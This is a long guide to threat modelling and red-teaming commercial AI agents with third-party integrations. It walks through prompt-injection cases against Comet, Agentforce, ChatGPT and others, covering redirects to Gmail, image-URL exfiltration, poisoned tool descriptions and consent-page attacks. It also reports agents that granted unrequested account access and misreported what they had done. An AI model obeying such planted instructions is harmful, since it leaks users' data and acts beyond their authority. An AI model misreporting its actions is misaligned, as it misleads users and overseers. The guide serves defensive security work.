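# Threat modelling before red-teaming commercial AI agents with third-party integrations

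## Connected agents and the questions a threat model asks

An AI agent is a software product in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools on a user's behalf. Commercial agents read mail, book meetings, search shared files and update customer records through integrations, which are connections that let the agent read from or act in an outside service. Vendors also call them connectors. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes that "agent" has no settled definition. Its working description, a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user, is close to the one used here.

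Security researchers can avoid a good deal of undirected testing by writing a threat model before they attack a connected agent. They work out what data the agent can reach, who can place content in front of it, and whether that content can change what it does. These questions follow from how a connected agent works.

### The office assistant

The worked example from here on is an invented office assistant with five integrations. A company gives it to its staff, and each employee connects it to their work accounts and types requests in a chat window.

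| Integration | What the assistant can read | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Messages | Send messages |
| Calendar | Events | Invite people to events |
| Shared drive | Files | Share files with others |
| Customer database | Customer records | Update records |
| Web page reader | Web pages | Fetch a page from a given address |

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and set up any meeting a customer has requested. The vendor's software sends the model the vendor's instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request. The model cannot open the mailbox itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a model only emits a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and ordinary code then runs the operation. Here the code fetches the new messages and adds their text to the model's input. The software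 then calls the model again, and the model produces either another tool request, such as one for a calendar invitation, or a final answer.

This cycle is the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent. The software appends each tool result to the existing prompt, and when the user sends a new message in the same conversation, it includes the earlier messages and tool calls again. This matters for security because an email that the office assistant read at nine o'clock can still be part of its input at ten, when the employee asks for something unrelated, unless the software has since condensed the conversation.

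### Instructions and data in one stream

By the second pass through the loop, the vendor's instructions, the employee's request and an email from a stranger are all in a single sequence of text. The software labels the parts. Bolin lists four roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Some vendors give tool results a role of their own, while Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an interface that puts them in marked blocks inside user messages. In either case, the label is a hint to the model about how to treat the text, and nothing outside the model enforces it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

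SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in older software. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input is added, so the database can never parse the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the success of this method to SQL's grammar, which, unlike that of natural language, lets a parser tell code from data.

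The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a blunter view in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. Internally, a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the categories of "data" and "instruction" do not exist at that level. *Adaptive Evaluation* treats prompt injection as the newest member of an old family, while David C thinks the resemblance misleads people, but they agree that the database fix does not carry over.

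*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) concludes that models judge where text comes from by how it sounds. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They used identical text wrapped in different role labels for the training, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then took a short conversation about gardening and relabelled all of it as user text. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% for reasoning, the same as under the correct labels, and 2% for user text. This case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers report the same tendency in others. If their conclusion is right, an email's label will not reliably stop a model from treating it as a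 request from the employee when it is phrased like one.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. It hides instructions in content the agent reads, and these redirect the agent's behaviour. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The candidate can do this without any access to the system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise centres its definition on instructions from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

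A connected agent can take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in the company's Atlas browser. An automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. The user later made a harmless request for a draft out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read the planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI used the finding to strengthen the product, so the example is evidence about Atlas as it stood in late 2025.

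### Threat models and red-team tests

A threat model is a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and what defences are in place. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes threat modelling as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks early, and advises teams to consider assets before attacks. For the office assistant, the assets would include the customer records and the mailbox contents, as well as less tangible things such as the accuracy of those records and the trust of people who receive mail in an employee's name.

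A red-team test is a deliberate attack on the working product by people who intend to report what they find. The threat model describes a path that could exist, and the test provides evidence of whether that path works against a particular version and configuration of the product. Each can correct the other. For example, a tester may find a tool that the documentation omits, and another path must then be added to the threat model.

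Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the team first modelled the system and then, in April 2025, demonstrated several exploits. In each, a user asked for a summary of a web page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Threat modelling had led the team to the tools that made this possible, but testing also produced a result that the threat model could not have predicted. One of the planted texts contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the team corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it.

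Such surprises are a reason to record threat modelling and red-teaming separately. Microsoft points out that a generative system can produce different outputs from the same input on different runs. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack path is closed, and the path should stay in the threat model until there is stronger evidence than a single refusal.

Modellers usually draw the system before they write about it. In a data-flow diagram, boxes represent the parts that process or store data, as well as outside people and services, and arrows represent the data that moves between them. A trust boundary is a line across an arrow where data passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. For Comet, Trail of Bits drew two zones: the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions.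 The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history created the data paths between the zones. In the office assistant, a customer's email crosses one boundary when it enters the mailbox and another when the software copies its text into the model's input. The second crossing deserves more attention than it tends to get, because the model then receives the email and the employee's request together, with no enforced separation between them. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right.

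Such diagrams are limited when the system contains an agent. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two members of NVIDIA's AI red team at the Black Hat security conference, grades agents by autonomy. In the simplest, a linear chain of calls, the designer knows the whole data flow in advance. In a branching system, the input determines which route the data takes, but the designer can still trace every route. In a system with loops, the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The office assistant is a looping system, so its diagram can show which flows are possible but little about the order in which they will occur.

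### The questions

With the diagram in hand, the modeller has three questions to answer.

1. What can the agent reach? This is its data access: everything it can read or change with the authority it has been given, whether or not the task needs it.
2. Who can deliver content to it? Each route by which an outsider can place content where the agent will read it is a delivery channel. Anyone who knows an employee's address has one into the office assistant's mailbox.
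3. Can that content influence it? Influence means a change in the agent's actions that the content caused and the user did not ask for.

The fourth question, which follows from the first three, is what can then happen. The answer depends on the agent's sinks, the actions or outputs that can send data out, change state or have a lasting effect. Sending a message and updating a customer record are both sinks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the same vocabulary and states that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink.

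An attacker can cause harm through an agent without access to confidential data. The Frontier Model Forum highlights a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. It is a good test for theft, but a modeller who checked only for the trifecta would miss other attacks. For example, an attacker who wants the office assistant to overwrite a customer's delivery address needs no secret or outbound message, only a channel, influence and permission to update the record.

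Lynch and Harang condense much of this into a three-step pattern they call the "Universal Antipattern" (an antipattern is a common design that causes trouble). Untrusted input enters a system. Something that an adversary can manipulate, such as a language model, parses or alters the input. A tool or plugin then acts on the result. They also prompt the analyst to ask which inputs an attacker can control, what lies downstream and how weak it is, and where the tools run. The pattern covers delivery, influence and consequence, and is short enough to remember during a design meeting. It has no separate step for data access, but one of the principles they attach to it is that an attacker can use whatever the model can see.

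NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, the written companion to the talk, describes a case that shows why the middle step needs separate study. The researchers built a mock software project on GitHub, a site where outsiders can file bug reports and propose changes, and planted a false bug report containing a harmful command. A demonstration agent from Anthropic, released with a warning about prompt injection, ran the command when a user asked for help with open issues. Cursor, a commercial coding tool, warned the user and refused. The researchers then moved the harmful code into a software package and proposed adding it to the project. Cursor installed the package while testing the proposed change, and the code ran. All three attempts used similar delivery channels and had similar intended effects, and the outcome depended on how the agent handled what it read.

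NVIDIA advises designers to "assume prompt injection", that is, to build as though an attacker already controls the model's output. This is sound for design because a safeguard that holds under that assumption does not depend on the model's judgement. People planning a test still need to establish whether an attacker can influence the output, because their time is limited and measured success rates vary between products.

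### What different testers can see

How well testers can answer these questions depends on their relationship with the vendor. A team hired by the vendor can ask for architecture documents and talk to the engineers, so it can draw most of the diagram from evidence, within the contract's scope and time limits. Trail of Bits, for example, worked closely with Perplexity's staff, and its model of Comet covered the servers as well as the browser.

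The vendor's own team can see more of the system than outsiders can. OpenAI lists its advantages over external attackers as full access to its models, a deep understanding of its defences, and computing power. Its automated attacker for Atlas could test an injection in a simulator and receive a complete trace of the target agent's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI does not disclose to outside users. The trace can show at which step an attack failed, and the attacker used it to revise the next attempt. However, employees share the designers' assumptions about which inputs are safe, which is one argument for hiring outsiders as well.

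An outside researcher may have only a user account. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports how Brave, which was developing its own browser agent, did this kind of research on Perplexity's Comet. According to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*, Brave found that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's instructions, and reported the flaw to Perplexity. This is the same weakness that Trail of Bits exploited under contract, so outsiders can also get serious results.

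Testing without inside access changes what the results mean. An outsider has to reconstruct the list of tools from permission screens, public documentation and the agent's behaviour, and should mark those parts of the diagram as inferred. Failed attacks are even harder to interpret. If a planted email has no effect on the office assistant, the tester can't tell from the chat window whether the model ignored it, a filter removed it, or the mailbox search never returned it.

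## What data the agent can reach, and with whose authority

Data access includes whatever the agent's authority allows, so a modeller who writes "can read mail" in the threat model has recorded only part of it. People often confuse four things here, and the office assistant's mailbox has an example of each:

- The permission is what someone approved, such as "read your email".
- The coverage is the data that the permission opens in practice. For an employee of ten years, this may be tens of thousands of messages, with payslips and contracts among them.
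- The retrieved data is what the agent fetches for one task, such as this morning's new messages.
- The retained data is what the agent's input or saved memory already contains, such as a message it read an hour ago.

The threat model should record coverage, meaning all the data that a permission lets the agent reach. Two employees can approve the same permission and expose very different data, because coverage depends on what their mailboxes hold and what colleagues have shared with them. The data the agent retrieves in a normal run is a poor substitute, because an attacker who can influence the agent may get it to search for something else, and the permission will allow the search.

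Retained data needs its own entry because the agent can disclose it without fetching anything else. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of the risks in agent systems, notes that agents collect some context passively, such as the contents of recently opened documents, and may also keep facts in memory between interactions. CometJacking, an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, partly targeted this retained data. According to Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), researchers at the security company LayerX hid instructions in a link's address. The instructions told the assistant to consult its memory and connected services instead of searching the web.

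OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses a wider term, "reachable surface", which also includes the actions an agent can perform and the destinations it can send to. In one of its examples, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad message, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive record and may be able to disclose it by another permitted route.

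### Delegated authority

An agent's only rights to data, such as someone's mailbox, are those that a person or company has delegated to it, usually through OAuth, a service account or a browser session.

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. When an employee connects the office assistant to the mailbox, the vendor's software sends the employee to the mail provider's consent page, which lists the application, the account and the scopes, which are the kinds of access requested. If the employee approves, the provider issues a token that the vendor's software presents with every later request. Google's Gemini Agent reaches Gmail, Calendar and Drive through OAuth permissions tied to the individual user, according to Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks*. Scopes limit what the agent can reach, but the limits are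 often broad. A scope for reading mail typically opens the whole mailbox, because nobody can say in advance which messages a future task will need.

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. If the company connected the customer database through one, every employee's assistant would share that login and its access rights. A salesperson who can normally open only her own region's records might then obtain any record by asking the assistant. OpenAI advises companies to avoid long-lived or shared credentials and to use short-lived ones that cover a particular task and resource, with a separate authorisation check at the resource.

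A browser agent can use the employee's existing logins. When someone signs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that identifies them and sends it with later requests to that site, including requests the agent makes. Nobody approves a scope for the agent, and the website may not detect that an agent is involved. An analysis of Comet from United Nations University lists single sign-on sessions and administrator access to cloud services among the things the agent can reach. It adds that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the human user.

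In all these arrangements, a service can confirm that a credential is valid without confirming that the user wanted the action. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to enter into.

### The confused deputy

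Security engineers have called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it, so the debugging output overwrote the records.

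A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. In Hardy's example, the program was a compiler. He traced the problem to its having two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own, and no way to state which it was using. He also observed that the compiler's debugging code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler extra permission. Adding an integration can likewise make an agent's existing features unsafe. A feature that summarises web pages may be harmless while the agent can read only public sites, but may expose private mail once the employee connects a mailbox.

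*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured this failure in browser agents. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note planted on the page claimed that an access review was holding up the work and linked to a consent page on another site. The agent followed the link and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user delegated some setup work in general terms, and the page supplied an address where the service would send the account's future billing events. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agent used the user's signed-in session to complete the unauthorised action that the attacker's text called for.

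These figures don't carry over directly to commercial products, because Hossen used an open-source framework with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and a simulated service that asked for no further confirmation. Wording also mattered. In a side experiment, a less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with an older OpenAI model. Hossen's results still show that an agent's access can grow during a task. An agent that can open a consent page may be able to give an outsider access that outlasts the session, and an inventory made before the task would not include that access.

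Hossen also compared two defences. The first, an instruction that only the user's task could authorise access, still let 7 of 10 consent attacks through with Claude Haiku 4.5. The second, a check in the service itself, compared each request with what the user's task had named. It rejected the request in all 70 attack runs and allowed all 73 legitimate ones. Outside the laboratory, the service would need two things that the test environment supplied: a way to tell that an agent is driving the session, and the limits of the task, sent by a route that web pages cannot write to.

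### Building the access inventory

The tester's inventory should record what the agent can reach, under whose authority, and how the tester knows. The easiest way to start is to connect a test account and copy the application, account and scopes from each consent screen. In a common form of OAuth, the consent page's URL contains the application's identifier and the requested scopes, so even an outsider can record the exact scopes instead of the page's friendlier description of them.

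The list of tools comes next and shows what the agent can do with those permissions. A team hired by the vendor can ask for it. OpenAI recommends that companies keep their own inventory of approved capabilities and record the expected effect of each. It also warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, so each entry needs a date and, where possible, a product version.

Documentation is quick to read, but its omissions prove little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of deployed agents, found no disclosure of third-party testing for Comet. Trail of Bits had tested the browser in April 2025 but did not publish its account until February 2026.

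Testers can fill some of the gaps by examining network traffic and the software on their own machine. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* describes how a security research team examined the messages between the browser and Perplexity's servers, along with the code of three built-in browser extensions. The team found tools for opening tabs, fetching pages, clicking and filling in forms, as well as connectors to nine outside services, including Slack, GitHub, Notion and Gmail. It also found code that keeps the agent away from the browser's internal settings pages, local file addresses and any domain that Perplexity or the user has blocked. This method can miss tools that run entirely on the vendor's servers, because they may leave little trace in the traffic.

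Marked dummy records provide the most direct evidence of what the agent can reach. The tester places an invented record containing a unique random string in each data store, then checks whether the string appears in an answer or an outgoing request. Hossen used random markers in this way to detect completed attacks, and *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents in sandboxes stocked with synthetic private data. For the office assistant, useful dummy records include an archived email, an entry in a colleague's shared calendar and a customer record outside the employee's region, because each tests a boundary that the consent screen leaves vague. A marker that appears shows that the agent can reach that record, but a missing marker doesn't show that it can't, since the agent may have searched badly. Dummy records also keep real customer data out of the test results.

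Asking the agent what it can access can produce useful leads, but its answer is weak evidence. The model generates the answer from its training and the text in its input, without inspecting the token or the provider's permission settings. The answer may omit tools that the vendor's software loads only when a task calls for them. It may also include access that the agent does not have, because limits may be in ordinary code outside the model, as Comet's blocked addresses are.

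An agent can also misreport what it has done. Hossen examined the final answers from 53 consent attacks that the service had blocked. In two, the agent said it had approved the access, although no grant existed. In another 49, it listed approving the access review as a next step for the user, which passed the attacker's request to the person whose approval the attacker needed. A tester should therefore check the account's own settings for the grant.

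### The Comet audit

In the April 2025 audit, Trail of Bits used the threat model to identify the tools that link Comet's two trust zones. A tool that fetches web pages can also fetch private mail when the browser holds the user's logins, so its description in an inventory can understate what it can reach.

Every exploit tried to steal Gmail messages through a request for a page summary. Using the same goal each time made the techniques easy to compare, but it did not show how much else the assistant could have reached. The team built five exploits from four families of techniques: instructions about how to summarise the page, fake security mechanisms, fake system instructions and fake user requests.

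| Exploit | Pretext on the attacker's page | Technique families |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | An abuse check requires the text of a second page | Fake security mechanism |
| Fragments | The article comes in pieces that the assistant must fetch and join | Summarisation instructions |
| Fragments with a warning | The same, with a threat that poor work will lead to shutdown | Summarisation instructions, fake system instructions |
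| Security validator | A new policy requires a check of the content before any summary | Fake security mechanism, fake system instructions |
| User impersonation | A message in the user's name sends the assistant to another page and permits it to share data | Fake user request, summarisation instructions |

Most of the exploits reached the mail through a redirect. The page gave the assistant an address that looked like part of the job but redirected to Gmail. The user was already signed in, so Gmail returned the inbox. The assistant treated the messages as the missing piece of the article or the text to be checked, and submitted them to the attacker's server. In the impersonation exploit, the second page sent the assistant to Gmail openly, relying on the permission the first page had claimed to give.

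The shutdown warning stopped working once the team corrected its spelling. Trail of Bits calls the result surprising and offers no explanation. It is a single observation on one version of the product, so it is weak evidence that bad spelling helps attackers in general. The assistant could still reach Gmail just as easily after the correction, which is why the data-access entry should not depend on whether a particular attack works.

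In July 2025, Brave separately found that a similar attack could start from a page the attacker did not own. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the discussion, the assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address. It then started a login with that address, and Perplexity emailed a one-time password. The assistant read the password in the user's signed-in Gmail and posted it with the email address in a reply to the original comment. The attacker could then use them to take over the Perplexity account.

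Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading pages on another. Chaikin and Sahib argue that the policy gives no protection here because the assistant works with the user's full privileges across every signed-in site. The assistant reads one site and then acts on another, so no script crosses the boundary.

Researchers later reached data beyond websites. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, a user asked Comet to accept a meeting, and instructions in the calendar invitation led the agent to browse folders on the user's computer and read files. Zenity (2026) disclosed this and related flaws on 3 March. The Decoder reports a second attack, which used an unlocked password vault in the browser to take over a user's full 1Password account. Zenity Labs had found a block on local file addresses in Comet's code, but its attack still read local files,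 so a tester should check that such a block works in the installed version before relying on it.

An inventory of Comet's integrations would have omitted the local files and the password vault. Gmail is on Zenity Labs' list of connectors, but Trail of Bits and Brave both reached it through the browser's existing login, so removing the connector would not have closed either route. A browser agent's inventory therefore has to include every service with a live session in the browser profile and anything on the machine that the browser can open. Testers can keep the inventory manageable by using a fresh profile signed in only to test accounts. They should then ask what a typical employee's profile would add.

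### What Perplexity changed

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company find and close these gaps before launch, and says its threat-modelling framework now informs the company's continuing tests. In the Brave case, Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a first fix in place two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. The flaw appeared closed by 13 August, but after publishing its account on 20 August, Brave added that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications told reporters that the company had fixed the flaw, and Brave found new attack routes through screenshots two months later.

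Perplexity then added more general defences. Comet now shows a step-by-step record of its actions and has safeguards for logins and purchases, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The company also built BrowseSafe, a model that scans web pages for injected instructions. According to The Decoder, each check takes less than half a second, and the model has an F1 score of over 90%, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

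Chen and colleagues, several of them at Perplexity, have since published two smaller detectors and a far larger test set, built mostly from injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites. They also found that an automated attacker that could revise a failed injection after seeing the agent's response reached its goal in about 79% of cases, on average across the agents in the study.

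Detectors may reduce the chance that a page influences the agent, but they don't change what data it can reach. Blocking domains does limit that access, and Comet lets users choose which domains to block. Brave's proposal to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing would go further, because an agent asked to summarise a Reddit discussion would not need to run where the user's mail is open. The Decoder reports that some fixes Perplexity and 1Password shipped after Zenity's findings were opt-in, which left the default configuration exposed. The inventory should therefore describe the settings people actually use.

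### The office assistant's data access

The office assistant can reach four private stores. In this example, each employee connected their own accounts through OAuth, so the assistant has that employee's rights, within the limits of the OAuth scopes. The last column refers to the earlier request to go through the morning's mail and set up any meetings that customers want.

| Store | Permission | Coverage in practice | Retrieved for this task |
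|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read and send messages | Every folder and attachment, including password resets and one-time passwords | New messages |
| Calendar | Read events and invite people | The employee's events and any calendars that colleagues have shared | Events near the proposed times |
| Shared drive | Read and share files | The employee's files and everything open to the team or the whole company | Nothing |
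| Customer database | Read and update records | Every record that the employee's role can open | Perhaps the record of a customer who wrote in |

The modeller should carry the coverage column forward. The task needs nothing from the shared drive, but the drive stays in the threat model because the assistant can still read it. The employee's mailbox needs particular care because it could expose the employee's account at any service that emails login codes or password resets. Brave's attack used a signed-in mailbox to obtain a login code for a different account. New messages and any customer record the assistant fetched also count as retained data for the rest of the conversation.

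The web page reader gives the agent no access to additional private data if it runs on the vendor's servers without the employee's cookies. The modeller should test this by asking the agent to read a page that contains a marker and that only a signed-in employee can open. If the reader returns the marker, it is using the employee's login, and the table needs a row for every site where that employee is signed in.

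## Delivery channels, or who can write what the agent reads

Other people can write to the private stores that the office assistant reads. A stranger can send mail to the mailbox, and a colleague can put a file on the shared drive. These are delivery channels, the routes by which outsiders place content where the agent will read it. An outsider here is anyone who lacks the authority the agent is using, which can include a colleague.

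*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) advises modellers to list every input route for each part of the system, not just the obvious ones. Its list of input surfaces includes retrieved documents, emails, responses from outside services and the descriptions of the agent's own tools.

### What to record for each channel

An entry that says only "mailbox" gives a tester little to plan with. For each channel, the threat model should record:

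- who can write to it
- what writing costs, in money, effort and risk of exposure
- whether the agent reads it unprompted or only on request
- how much of the text survives processing
- whether the user sees the text
- how long it stays

Published labels such as "zero-click" don't reliably show what makes the agent read the attacker's content. The term suggests that the victim does nothing, yet Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* report on ChatGPT uses it for an attack in which the user uploads a file and asks for a summary. The security company Radware counts an attack through an uploaded file as one-click, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The tester should therefore record what the user does instead of relying on the label. It also matters whether the user has to choose the attacker's item. A request to go through the morning's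 mail covers every new message, including a stranger's.

Part of a text may not reach the model. A form may limit a field's length, and the agent's software may cut off long documents or strip out formatting. Testers can harmlessly measure how much of a long message gets through by placing numbered markers at intervals in it and asking the agent for the last one it can find.

What the user sees in a document can differ from what the model receives. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF. The quiz had two versions that looked identical on the page, but one contained a sixth problem that only software extracting the text could find. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The test was small and its content harmless, but it shows that checking the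 printed page is not enough to establish what the agent will read.

How long an attacker's text remains available to the agent matters because the attacker and the user rarely act at the same moment. Text in a customer record can remain there for months until someone asks about that customer, whereas a message has no effect if the employee deletes it unread.

### The main kinds

Email is usually the easiest channel for an attacker to use. Radware's ZombieAgent attack hid text in an incoming email, for example by making it white on a white background, and ChatGPT could act on it when the user asked about the message. TechRadar reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025 without explaining how. Calendar invitations are nearly as easy to send, and their text can have no effect until the user asks about the day's meetings, as in the Gemini case in The Hacker News' *Google Gemini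 Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026).

The people who plant hostile instructions in documents include job applicants and researchers who want a good result. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study that found hidden prompt injections in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés. It also describes academic preprints with concealed requests for favourable reviews. A modeller who considers only data thieves will leave such people out of the "who can write" column.

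Public web forms deserve suspicion because they move outside text into internal records. What a visitor types into a form on the company's website is stored in the customer database beside notes that staff wrote, and the agent cannot determine from that location where the text came from.

Issue trackers, where teams record faults and requests, do the same for software developers. The security firm Tenet showed that fake bug reports in Sentry, an error-monitoring service, could redirect coding agents. Hackread's *Agentjacking* relays Tenet's claim that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran its harmless test code. Tenet reported the issue to Sentry in June 2026, and Sentry responded with a content filter.

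Anyone can publish a web page, but the attacker still has to get the agent to visit it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two searches for planted instructions on the open web. Google searched an archive of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month and found that malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint, a security company, found a page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents that can make payments. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The 32% is a relative rise, so it gives little indication of how often an agent will encounter such a page. Forcepoint's search also relied partly on stock phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid.

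### Text from the integration itself

An integration also supplies its own text. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server, the program that offers a service's tools to the agent, sends a name and description for each tool. The agent's software typically sends these descriptions to the model with every user request, so the model reads them before it fetches any mail or files.

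A poisoned tool description contains instructions for the model, with or without an accurate description of the tool. These instructions can also affect how the model uses tools from other suppliers, because all the descriptions share one input. For example, a currency converter's description could contain an instruction to include the contents of recent mail in every conversion request, while the user may see only the converter's name.

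Few people can write to this channel, because an attacker has to publish an integration that someone installs or take over one already in use. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) includes compromised plugins among the supply-chain routes to a company's secrets. Once an attacker controls an integration, though, their text reaches all of its customers and stays until somebody notices.

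An employee approves an integration's description as it stands that day, but the server can send a different one at the next connection. The original approval still applies even if the supplier has since turned malicious, sold the product or lost control of its servers. A company can guard against this by keeping a copy of each approved description and reviewing any change before the agent uses it. To check whether a product does this, a tester can install their own harmless integration, change a marker in its description after approval, and see whether the product asks for approval again.

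### The second hop

The first item an outsider delivers need not contain any instructions. An email can ask a polite question and link to a page that contains the instructions, which the agent reads if it opens the link. A filter that scans only the email misses them, and the attacker can change the page after any scan.

One of Trail of Bits' exploits against Comet worked this way, with a first page that sent the assistant to a second. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* report on Jira, an issue tracker, describes a related attack in which a planted ticket directed the agent to a web page that supposedly held debugging information and asked for a summary. The researcher used the page's address to send out stolen data, but opening the page would also have brought its text into the agent's input.

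A page the agent fetches from a link should be trusted no more than the source of the link. Software that tracks where content came from may record the page as something the agent retrieved with its own tool, or judge it by its domain, but neither method identifies who chose the page. When the link comes from a stranger's email, the stranger has chosen what the agent reads next, so the page deserves no more trust than the email, even if it is on a respectable site. However, a link from the employee does not make a public page trustworthy. The agent can still read and summarise an untrusted page, as long as the software does not treat instructions on the page as the employee's.

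If a channel can carry a link and a tool can open it, the modeller should draw an arrow on the diagram from the channel to the tool. For the office assistant, this connects the mailbox, calendar, shared drive and customer database to the web page reader. A link to a shared file may create a second hop within the company's own systems.

### ForcedLeak

The first of two disclosed flaws is in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. Noma Security discovered the flaw and published it on 25 September 2025, and *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces its report.

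Anyone who could open a company's public sales-enquiry form could write to this channel. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission into a lead, which is a record of a potential customer. The form's first name and company fields allowed 40 characters each, and last name and email allowed 80, which Noma judged too short for an injection. The description field allowed 42,000. Short fields should still stay in the threat model, because 40 characters can hold a short web address that an agent could follow to a second source of content.

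Agentforce read the text when an employee asked it to check a named lead, answer that person's questions and draft an email with the results. It then worked through the planted questions too. It looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image, and loading the image sent them to a server Noma controlled. Noma wrote the employee's request itself and refined it until the attack worked, so the demonstration shows that a plausible request could trigger the attack, but not how often real employees would make one.

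The image could load because its domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, and Noma had bought it for $5. After Noma's report of 28 July 2025, Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Salesforce described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection" (The Hacker News, 2025). The change blocked this way of sending data out, but the public could still write to the form.

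In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed another attack on Agentforce, again through a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the form accepted arbitrary text from people who had not logged in, and that the agent could return lead data by email. Claw Times, citing a VentureBeat report, says Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for email actions.

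Zenity had also used a sign-up form against Einstein, another Salesforce assistant. In that demonstration, when a sales representative asked for their latest cases, the assistant replaced customers' email addresses with ones on the attacker's domain. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025. That was 17 days before Noma reported ForcedLeak. A channel can evidently remain usable after several fixes, so a tester should keep its entry after the vendor announces a patch.

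### Zenity's demonstrations

Zenity showed its AgentFlayer attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. One targeted ChatGPT's connectors to services such as Google Drive. Anyone able to get a document to the user could write what the agent read. Zenity Labs also considers a malicious insider who adds hidden text to every file they can edit and waits for a colleague to use one.

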